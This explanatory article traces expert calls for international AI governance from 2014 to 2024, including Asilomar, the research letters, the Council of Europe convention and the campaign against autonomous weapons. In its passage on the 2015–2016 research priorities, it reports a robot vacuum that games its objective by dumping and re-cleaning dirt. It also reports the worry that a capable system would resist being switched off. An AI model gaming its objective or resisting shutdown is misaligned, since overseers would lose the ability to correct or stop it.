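# Expert calls for strong international governance of AI, 2014 to 2024

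## What the calls were, and what kinds of institution they asked for

Between 2014 and 2024, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), heads of AI companies, safety organisations and former heads of government publicly asked for international rules on AI. The early texts were mostly general warnings. By late 2023 some campaigners were circulating draft treaties that would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model.

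Some experts wanted to stop weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Others were concerned about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) divides the dangers of advanced general-purpose systems into malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons, and malfunction, which ranges from biased or unreliable output to people losing control of a system altogether. Experts disagree about how likely or how near such a loss of control is, and some think it could end in human extinction.

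A call is a public text, such as an open letter, joint statement, paper, report or speech, in which people ask governments or developers to act on AI. It is a call for strong international governance if they ask for rules, institutions or limits that reach across borders. This excludes requests for more safety research, appeals to a single country's legislature, and codes of ethics that companies write for themselves.

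Some famous letters called for strong international governance only in part. Signatories of the March 2023 open letter wanted every laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for six months, a limit that would apply across borders, but they proposed no international body to oversee it. Two months later, signatories of a one-sentence statement on extinction risk called the problem a global priority but did not say what anyone should do about it. Both texts are relevant because many of the more specific proposals came from people who had signed them or were responding to them.

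### Why national law looked insufficient

Scholefield and colleagues collect the reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to domestic law. The simplest is that harm crosses borders. A country can regulate its own developers strictly and still suffer a cyberattack by someone using a model from abroad. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) add that national rules may fail even inside the state that passes them, since its residents can use foreign AI products. They also cite an estimate that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that estimate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. A government that had been monitoring a few laboratories would then have far more developers to monitor, many of them outside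 its jurisdiction.

Hardware also matters, because anyone who wants to check that others are keeping to an agreement needs to know where the specialised chips are. Their supply chain runs through several countries, so no government can easily check alone. Even so, a few allied governments can evidently do a good deal without a worldwide treaty. As Ho and colleagues note, the cloud-computing and chip industries sit in a small number of countries, and by 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had already restricted sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

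Competition between states matters more. A government that fears falling behind will hesitate to burden its own companies, and opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023. An agreement that also bound rival states would ease that fear. But the same rivalry makes states slow to join one, because each may suspect the others of cheating in secret or fear that inspectors will pass what they see to an adversary.

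Ho and colleagues also argue that international governance could help more countries benefit from AI. Developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, and common standards would help with this. Many poorer countries lack the computing power and trained people to benefit from AI at all, and international funding would help them get both.

A new organisation may not be necessary. Maas and Villalobos (2023) describe several alternatives in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI. A large jurisdiction can regulate at home and let the effects spread, as when companies worldwide adapt to European Union law so they can keep selling there. Many international lawyers hold that the law on human rights and state responsibility already covers AI. Existing agencies could also take on AI as an extra task. Maas and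 Villalobos focus on new institutions, but they warn that people who model proposals on decades-old organisations often underestimate how far states have since moved towards extending existing bodies and norms.

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick went further in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They expected a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies with different members, and thought non-binding agreements were the realistic way to begin. Part of their evidence came from internet governance, where governments' disputes over censorship and privacy have spilled into elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. They and the advocates of a treaty disagree largely about timing. Klein and Patrick allowed that non-binding agreements might lead to firmer ones, but people who expect dangerous systems within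 a few years doubt there is time for a slow start.

### Declarations, framework conventions and treaties with verification

The calls also differ in how strongly they would bind governments. In a declaration, governments state principles or intentions without taking on legal duties. Lawyers class such texts as soft law, along with recommendations, voluntary codes and technical standards. A state that ignores soft law does not break international law, but soft law can still change behaviour because governments copy it into their own statutes and critics can hold them to it.

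A framework convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Its obligations are broad at first, and the parties add detail later through further agreements called protocols. The standard example is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in force since 1994, which set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and created a regular conference of the parties to work out the rest. Villalobos and Maas recommended this form for AI in a paper that Scholefield and colleagues discuss. It would let governments accept precise duties where the science and the political will allowed, and vaguer ones elsewhere. To reduce the risk that the convention would stay vague, they advised its drafters to list the intended protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them.

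The most demanding form is a binding treaty with specific obligations and verification, a way for parties to check that the others comply. Nuclear non-proliferation works this way, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Verification is usually the hardest part to negotiate. Ho and colleagues contrast the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose negotiators struggled over verification, with the Biological Weapons Convention, for which states have failed to agree on a verification system. Calls for "a treaty" may therefore mean very different things, depending on whether they include verification.

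### What an international body can do

Ho and colleagues wrote the paper that gives the clearest vocabulary for comparing the calls. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, as well as academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They identified eight functions, among them building consensus on risks, setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped these functions into four imagined institutions:

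- a Commission on Frontier AI, to assess the evidence on risks and opportunities
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to develop or buy advanced systems and widen access to them
- an AI Safety Project, to carry out technical safety research on a large scale

The paper is closer to a list of options than a demand for them. It raises serious doubts about each institution and does not claim that this grouping is the best one.

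Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. Their scheme largely overlaps with that of Ho and colleagues, but it treats emergency response as its own model and separates forums for political agreement from bodies that coordinate regulation. Merging those last two leaves six functions.

| Function | What the body does | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
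| Scientific assessment | Weighs the research and reports to governments, without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Setting standards | Agrees common rules and helps states put them into national law | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Inspection and enforcement | Checks whether states or companies comply, and may restrict those that do not | IAEA |
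| Joint research | Pools money, staff and equipment from many countries | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory |
| Emergency response | Warns governments of an accident and helps them coordinate | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| Sharing of benefits | Brings a technology to people who could not otherwise obtain it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

International standards can put strong pressure on governments. According to Ho and colleagues, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, so a government that wants its airlines to fly abroad has a strong reason to comply. They imagine states similarly refusing to import AI systems from uncertified countries. Many governments also follow the Financial Action Task Force's anti-money-laundering standards without being full members, because they think it is in their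 interest. The weakness of international standards is that they take a long time to agree on, while AI changes quickly. Ho and colleagues remark that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

Inspection can be more or less intrusive. In the lightest form, states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force conduct more intrusive reviews, checking whether a country has adopted the right regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The most intrusive proposals would have inspectors find and visit large data centres, roughly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Agreement is harder to reach on more intrusive inspection, but Maas and Villalobos still found proposals for enforcement bodies "particularly widespread", many of them modelled on the IAEA.

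"Joint research" can mean two different things. The AI Safety Project would study how to make systems reliable while companies went on building them, and would depend on those companies for access to their models. Some other authors want a single international laboratory with a monopoly on the most dangerous development, which would in effect ban everyone else from doing it. People have asked for a "CERN for AI" without having either version clearly in mind.

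Sharing benefits is partly a bargaining tool, since access to advanced systems could reward states that accept the rules. It also creates a risk, because a general-purpose system that helps a hospital may also help an attacker. Maas and Villalobos found few proposals for emergency response. One likely objection, they suggested, is that governments might be unable to agree on countermeasures and carry them out quickly enough once a dangerous system was in use.

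They concluded that most proposals in the literature were vague and did not specify the features an institution would need to work.

### The international rules of 2014 and 2024

In 2014 no intergovernmental organisation had adopted principles or rules written for AI in general. States' ordinary obligations, such as those under human rights law and the laws of war, applied to AI as they did to other technologies.

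By the end of 2024 there were many texts on AI governance, nearly all of them non-binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, supported by a much wider group of states, including China. Neither text creates treaty obligations. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Wade Hoxtell cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of them non-binding.

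The exception is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Governments negotiated it for about two years through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and it opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China.

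A signatory to the convention must not defeat its purpose, but becomes a full party only by ratifying it. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that only the European Union had ratified it by September 2026, so the first binding treaty on AI was not yet in force. The article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a treaty, but governments have so far used it mainly to show where they stand.

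Its content is also quite different from what most of the calls asked for. The convention (Council of Europe 2024) requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies when that use violates people's rights. Parties must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium (a temporary halt) or a ban, though each state decides this for itself. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, a state may either apply the convention's principles directly, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. Hoxtell expects the compromises on companies and national security to weaken the treaty, although he thinks compromise also made it easier for more countries to join.

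The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is less prominent but matters more for frontier AI, because it will usually cover the training of new models, which the drafters of 2023 wanted to limit. Each party must report on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and a conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but the convention does not provide for inspectors.

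## The first warnings, 2014 to 2017

Between May 2014 and January 2017, an article, a book, a remark at a conference, an open letter and a list of principles made concern about advanced AI widely known. None contained a major request to governments. The article and the letter were requests for research, while the book and the principles proposed norms for the people who develop AI. Only Elon Musk, answering an audience question at the conference, suggested that public authorities might need to oversee AI, and he gave no details.

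### An article, a book and a remark

The British newspaper The Independent published the earliest of these warnings, *Stephen Hawking*, in May 2014. Hawking wrote the article with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that people should not dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, because no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain, and a machine that surpassed people could repeatedly improve its own design. They wrote that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

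Governments partly decide who controls a technology, but the article made no request of them. It complained that few people outside four non-profit institutes were seriously studying the risks, and closed by saying everyone should ask what they could do now to improve the odds. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, described the article as a call for more research. MIT News read a version in the Huffington Post as mainly a call for more spending on such research. The article mentioned a treaty banning autonomous weapons only as something the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated.

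The Future of Life Institute, one of the four institutes, was only two months old. Tegmark had founded it in March 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the researchers Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute went on to organise the 2015 letter, the Asilomar principles and several of the later calls.

Later in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. He worried about a race in which several teams are close to building such a system and the first to succeed gains a great deal. Precautions slow a team down, so every team is tempted to skimp on them. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a summary written for an online reading group in 2015, Bostrom expected collaboration to make the result safer, spread the gains more equally, and slow progress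 enough for people to think about their response.

Bostrom thought it best to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will be ahead and therefore who would lose by sharing, but few people take the project seriously at that stage. As a first step, he suggested that people endorse a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He also discussed the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but his own principle did not require any institution. One member of the reading group doubted that the principle would hold in a real race, writing that everyone would support it beforehand but whoever gained a lead would be unlikely to share it.

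In August 2014, Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October he took questions at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he guessed AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". The article's headline mentioned the threat but not the oversight. Musk did not say which agency should oversee AI or what kind of system it should cover.

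### The research letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) described it as a private meeting, funded by Jaan Tallinn, between leading AI researchers and people from other disciplines. The meeting resulted in a list of research priorities, and on 11 January the institute announced an open letter supporting the list.

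In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), signatories recommended more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are "robust and beneficial", and wrote that these systems "must do what we want them to do". They did not mention governments or regulation.

*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, initially listed just over 70 signatories. The total had reached nearly 7,000 by the time AI Magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the institute's own page later showed 11,251. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, the three founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of the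 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society.

The letter was deliberately broad. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who thought superintelligence might end humanity and people like Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who felt that one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name. Both groups could support more research. Some journalists still read more into the letter than it contained. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* said the signatories were pushing for "responsible AI oversight", although it also said they did not want to ban AI research.

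The longer document attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), came closer to public policy. It left researchers several questions that later campaigners would have to answer, such as whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether such a ban could be enforced. It also suggested criteria for judging any policy on AI, starting with whether others can verify compliance and whether the policy is enforceable. The only new regulator it mentioned was a Federal Robotics Commission for the United States, an idea from the law professor Ryan Calo.

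Most of the paper is about engineering. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The fault is in the instructions, which the robot follows exactly. Russell and colleagues expected such mistakes to do more harm as systems grew more powerful. They also worried that a capable system would resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

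The request for research quickly attracted private money. Musk gave the institute $10 million that month, and it awarded $7 million to 37 projects in its first round of grants.

### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar on the Californian coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017. More than 100 researchers in AI, economics, law, ethics and philosophy took part and produced a list of 23 principles. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) later had 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from researchers in AI and robotics. Hawking, Musk, Bengio and LeCun signed again, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

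Two of the principles cover the aims and funding of research. Most of the others describe how developers and their systems should behave, for instance by respecting privacy or making it possible to find out why a system caused harm. One principle recommends "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, but none calls for a government to pass a law, set up an agency or negotiate a treaty.

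Some of the principles would nevertheless be very demanding if enforced as rules. The principle on race avoidance requires teams to cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Somebody would first have to write those standards, since there were no common ones for advanced AI in 2017. Each team would also need a way to see what its rivals were doing, because a company that delays a product for safety loses out if its competitors do not. Competition authorities might also object, because they are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold products back.

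The principle on an AI arms race is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", without specifying by whom. Only states could carry it out, and they would have to agree on which weapons to limit and then check on each other. Signatories of the institute's separate 2015 letter on weapons had gone further and asked for a ban. Despite its title, the principle covers only weapons, so a race between governments to build the most capable general-purpose system would not violate it.

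The principle on the common good repeats Bostrom's wording almost unchanged, but adds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". A strict reading would forbid governments from building superintelligence for national advantage and companies from building it mainly for their shareholders. Some authority would have to decide which systems count as superintelligent, which ethical ideals are widely shared, and how to divide the benefits. It would need power over both companies and states, which is more than most later campaigners asked for. The signatories could easily agree to this in 2017 because nobody was close to building superintelligence, so the principle didn't yet require them to do anything.

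The principles are not binding. People signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature did not commit DeepMind or its owner, Google. Key terms are undefined, including the "strict safety and control measures" that one principle requires for systems that can improve or copy themselves. There is no body to interpret the text, and signatories do not have to report what they have done.

The California legislature came closest to officially adopting the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) announced that the legislature had unanimously adopted "legislation" supporting them on 30 August 2018. This was a resolution, which expressed approval but placed no duty on developers. Members tried again with the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), another resolution to support the principles as "guiding values" for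 AI and related public policy.

### The precedent of 1975

The organisers chose a place that scientists associate with self-regulation. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a microbe that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and they largely did.

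In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed special facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few were too dangerous to do for the time being. The following year the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding.

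Unlike Berg and his colleagues, AI researchers in 2017 could not describe in a few sentences the experiments they were worried about. Their principles mention systems that rapidly improve themselves, but nobody had built one or could say which ordinary experiment might lead to one.

The two fields were more alike in the number of laboratories involved. Recombinant DNA was a new technique that few groups had mastered by 1974. Anyone could download machine learning software in 2017, but a fairly small number of companies and universities did the most advanced work, so an agreement among them would have covered much of what worried the signatories.

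The comparison with the biologists is weakest on funding. Google and Facebook paid for their own AI research, so no public funder could impose the Asilomar principles on them as grant conditions. Even the American guidelines of 1976 did not bind companies that took no federal money. Governments would have had to legislate to bind AI companies, and the 2017 participants did not ask for that. Nor did they stop any of their own work, whereas the biologists had already paused theirs and had good reason to agree on rules quickly.

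The 1975 meeting is also a limited precedent for international governance. Scientists from several countries took part, but national authorities made the rules, and no treaty followed.

### Was it too early to worry?

The requests were modest partly because there was not yet any powerful general-purpose AI system for governments to limit. Hawking and his co-authors cited self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and voice assistants on phones as evidence of rapid progress. The 2015 letter listed speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. By the time of the Asilomar conference, DeepMind's AlphaGo had also beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, but it could do nothing else.

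Many researchers thought the worry was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared it in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. An AAAI panel that met in 2008 and 2009 had been sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster, but it still recommended more research on the subject.

*Superintelligence 28* includes more specific doubts from the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In many of his proposals, Bostrom assumed that progress would be quick once AI came near human level. Brundage argued that a secretive international project would make less sense if progress were slow. He also thought Bostrom's model of a race was probably too simple. Customers might prefer companies that behave ethically, and AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. In either case, companies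 would have their own reasons to invest in safety.

Hawking and his co-authors answered the objection that it was too early to worry by saying that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, people would not wait until they landed to prepare. The comparison assumes that superhuman AI will arrive, which the sceptics doubted. Russell and colleagues argued more carefully. They accepted that researchers disagreed widely about the chances of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks, but thought few would confidently call those chances negligible. As a warning against such confidence, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They also rejected the "anti-AI" label that some people had given their research agenda.

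The Rutherford story shows that eminent sceptics can be wrong, but many predictions in AI's history have overestimated how fast the field would progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Russell and colleagues made a better argument by comparing AI safety research to home insurance. People insure their houses even though a fire is unlikely, and in the same way a small chance of very powerful AI justifies a modest investment in making it safe. The argument depends on the investment being modest, such as a few million dollars for research. A treaty that stopped companies from training more powerful models would require a far greater sacrifice, and its supporters would have to show that the danger was a good deal more likely, or closer, than Russell and colleagues had needed to claim in 2015.

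## The campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons

Six months after the research letter, many of the same people called for a weapons ban that only governments could impose. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

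More AI researchers were calling for a ban than ever before, but they were joining an existing campaign. Human rights groups had founded the coalition Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments had begun discussing the weapons in Geneva the following year. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he wanted the letter to "help move the UN talks along".

### Two letters and a pledge

A day after the announcement, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from other people. The signatories included 14 current and former presidents of the field's professional associations. Hawking, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also signed. Stop Killer Robots (2015) later reported 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 researchers, about one in seven. The institute's page shows 34,378 signatures but does not list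 researchers separately.

The signatories asked for something narrower than a ban on all military AI. The word "offensive" excludes the guns on warships that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which many navies already had. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones are also excluded, as long as people make all the targeting decisions. The signatories did not define "meaningful human control". An operator with a few seconds to approve each target a computer proposes is in control in some sense, and diplomats still disagree about whether that is enough.

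In August 2017 the founders of AI and robotics companies wrote to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments were discussing autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page lists 110 signatories, although newspapers at the time reported 116. The founders felt responsible because others might turn their products into weapons. They urged governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, and complained that the UN had cancelled the first meeting of a new expert group because a few states had not paid their contributions. The founders did not use the word "ban" in the letter, although headlines described it as a call for one.

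The third text, the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge of 2018, has 5,218 signatures. Signatories promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons, and asked governments for strong laws against them. They could keep this promise without waiting for a treaty, but nobody checks whether they do. Organisations also signed, including DeepMind. In February 2025 Google, DeepMind's owner, removed a promise not to build weapons from its own AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. The change showed how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, though it did not break the 2018 pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

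### The argument of 2015

The signatories based their argument on the danger of an arms race. They did not argue that a machine must never kill, or that autonomous weapons would necessarily break the laws of war. They noted that replacing soldiers with machines would save lives on the side that had the machines but might make leaders readier to fight, and they left that debate open.

The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons argued that they would be feasible within years rather than decades, and that if one major military power pushed ahead, the others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, which require uranium or plutonium, autonomous weapons need no expensive or rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. The letter predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and that some would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through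 the black market. They would be well suited to assassination or to killing members of one ethnic group.

The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons and did not want others to tarnish the field by doing so. They worried that a public backlash could deprive society of AI's benefits.

The argument for a ban is weakest where it relies on the weapons being cheap. Cheap, ordinary materials make the weapons more dangerous, but they also make a ban harder to enforce, since inspectors have no equivalent of uranium to track. A treaty would also bind states rather than terrorists, so it would keep the weapons from terrorists only if they had to buy or steal what armies had mass-produced. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute as saying that some autonomous weapons are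 now easy "to purchase or even to create", including for criminal groups. If so, a ban on military production would come too late to keep the simplest versions from such groups, though it might still prevent them from getting the large numbers that the 2015 signatories feared most.

Events have partly confirmed the forecast. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties that a UN report counted for the first half of 2026. But an operator has usually chosen the target before the software takes over, and the Sudanese figure includes all drones, so neither example shows mass use of autonomous weapons as the letter defines them. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*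 (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread.

### The bans on chemical, biological and laser weapons

As evidence that a ban could work, the signatories pointed out that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported those against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space.

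Scientists did not always support such bans. In the 1920s the American Chemical Society lobbied against ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which outlawed the use of poison gas in war, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Governments' own military calculations probably mattered more than scientists' support.

Gas killed and maimed on a huge scale in the First World War, but it was much less useful against troops with masks and protective suits. After the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were already planning to destroy most of their stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also let governments check on each other. They declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague watch the stocks being destroyed and visit chemical plants. The convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, so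 companies can still make chlorine to treat water.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons without providing for inspectors. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons too slow and unpredictable to be of much use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

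The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent. Parties to the CCW adopted it by consensus in 1995, before any army had used the weapons widely. It covered only laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the lasers they valued far more, for measuring distances and guiding bombs. This ban also had no inspectors, but governments had little reason to cheat because they had not given up much.

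Autonomous weapons are harder to define than these because autonomy comes in degrees. Russell and his co-authors had already raised this problem in the longer research document of early 2015. A drone may search, navigate and recognise vehicles by itself while a soldier makes only the final decision, which may take a second.

Autonomous weapons also have much higher military value. An enemy can stop a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link, but a drone that finds its own target keeps going. One soldier can supervise many autonomous drones instead of piloting a single drone. A ban could also be hard to verify, because an autonomous drone and a piloted one may differ only in their software. A government could show inspectors the piloted version and install new software after they left.

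Landmines, which the signatories did not mention, may be a better comparison. An anti-personnel mine is useful and cheap, and it explodes when someone steps on it, without a human deciding to attack at that moment. Most states banned such mines in 1997 anyway because of the harm to civilians. That precedent suggests a narrower treaty on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It is easier to determine whether a weapon is designed to attack people than whether it is autonomous enough to ban, although compliance would still be hard to verify.

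### The case against a treaty

Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, notes that some governments think the existing law is sufficient. International humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A weapon that cannot be used in this way is unlawful whether a person or a machine aims it.

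Supporters of a treaty answer that this law depends on people judging each attack. A commander can weigh the likely harm from a bullet because its path is predictable. The ICRC objects that a person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when. It may also be unclear whom to prosecute if the weapon kills civilians. This argument is strong against a drone that searches a city for hours, but weaker against one that can attack only tanks, in a small area, for ten minutes. It therefore supports the ICRC's selective approach better than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

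Another objection to a ban is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could follow the laws of war more faithfully than soldiers, who get frightened, tired or vengeful. At the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States similarly claimed that autonomy could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. The 2015 signatories agreed that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians, but thought this possible without new tools for killing. They also feared that the weapons would spread, and greater precision protects civilians only when the weapon's owner wants to spare them. Software that recognises enemy uniforms could also help a warlord pick out a particular group of villagers. Public evidence cannot settle whether autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths, because armies rarely publish their weapons'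 error rates.

The hardest objection to answer is that a ban would be difficult to verify. A government that gave up autonomous weapons could be at a serious disadvantage if a rival secretly kept them. Supporters can point out that the bans on blinding lasers and biological weapons have no inspectors either, and that a ban would at least discourage arms companies from selling autonomous weapons openly. Still, the Soviet biological weapons programme showed how much a determined state can hide, and autonomous weapons are more tempting to states than biological ones.

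### Consensus in Geneva

The CCW is a framework convention, agreed in 1980, with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its parties, now 128 states, decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them objects. Major military powers can take part without fear of being outvoted, and a protocol they accept is more likely to change what armies do. But any one of them can also block a protocol, or demand weaker wording as a condition for letting the talks continue.

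The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014. They then set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. At their Sixth Review Conference in 2021, they failed to agree on starting treaty negotiations. In 2023 they gave the experts until 2026 to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

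Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it adopted another by 166 to 3. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes showed how few governments were openly opposed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

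By September 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts had also agreed on a draft text, and Austria's foreign minister said that states should not waste that progress. But American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

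In October 163 states supported a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty, which they wanted to finish within a year. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

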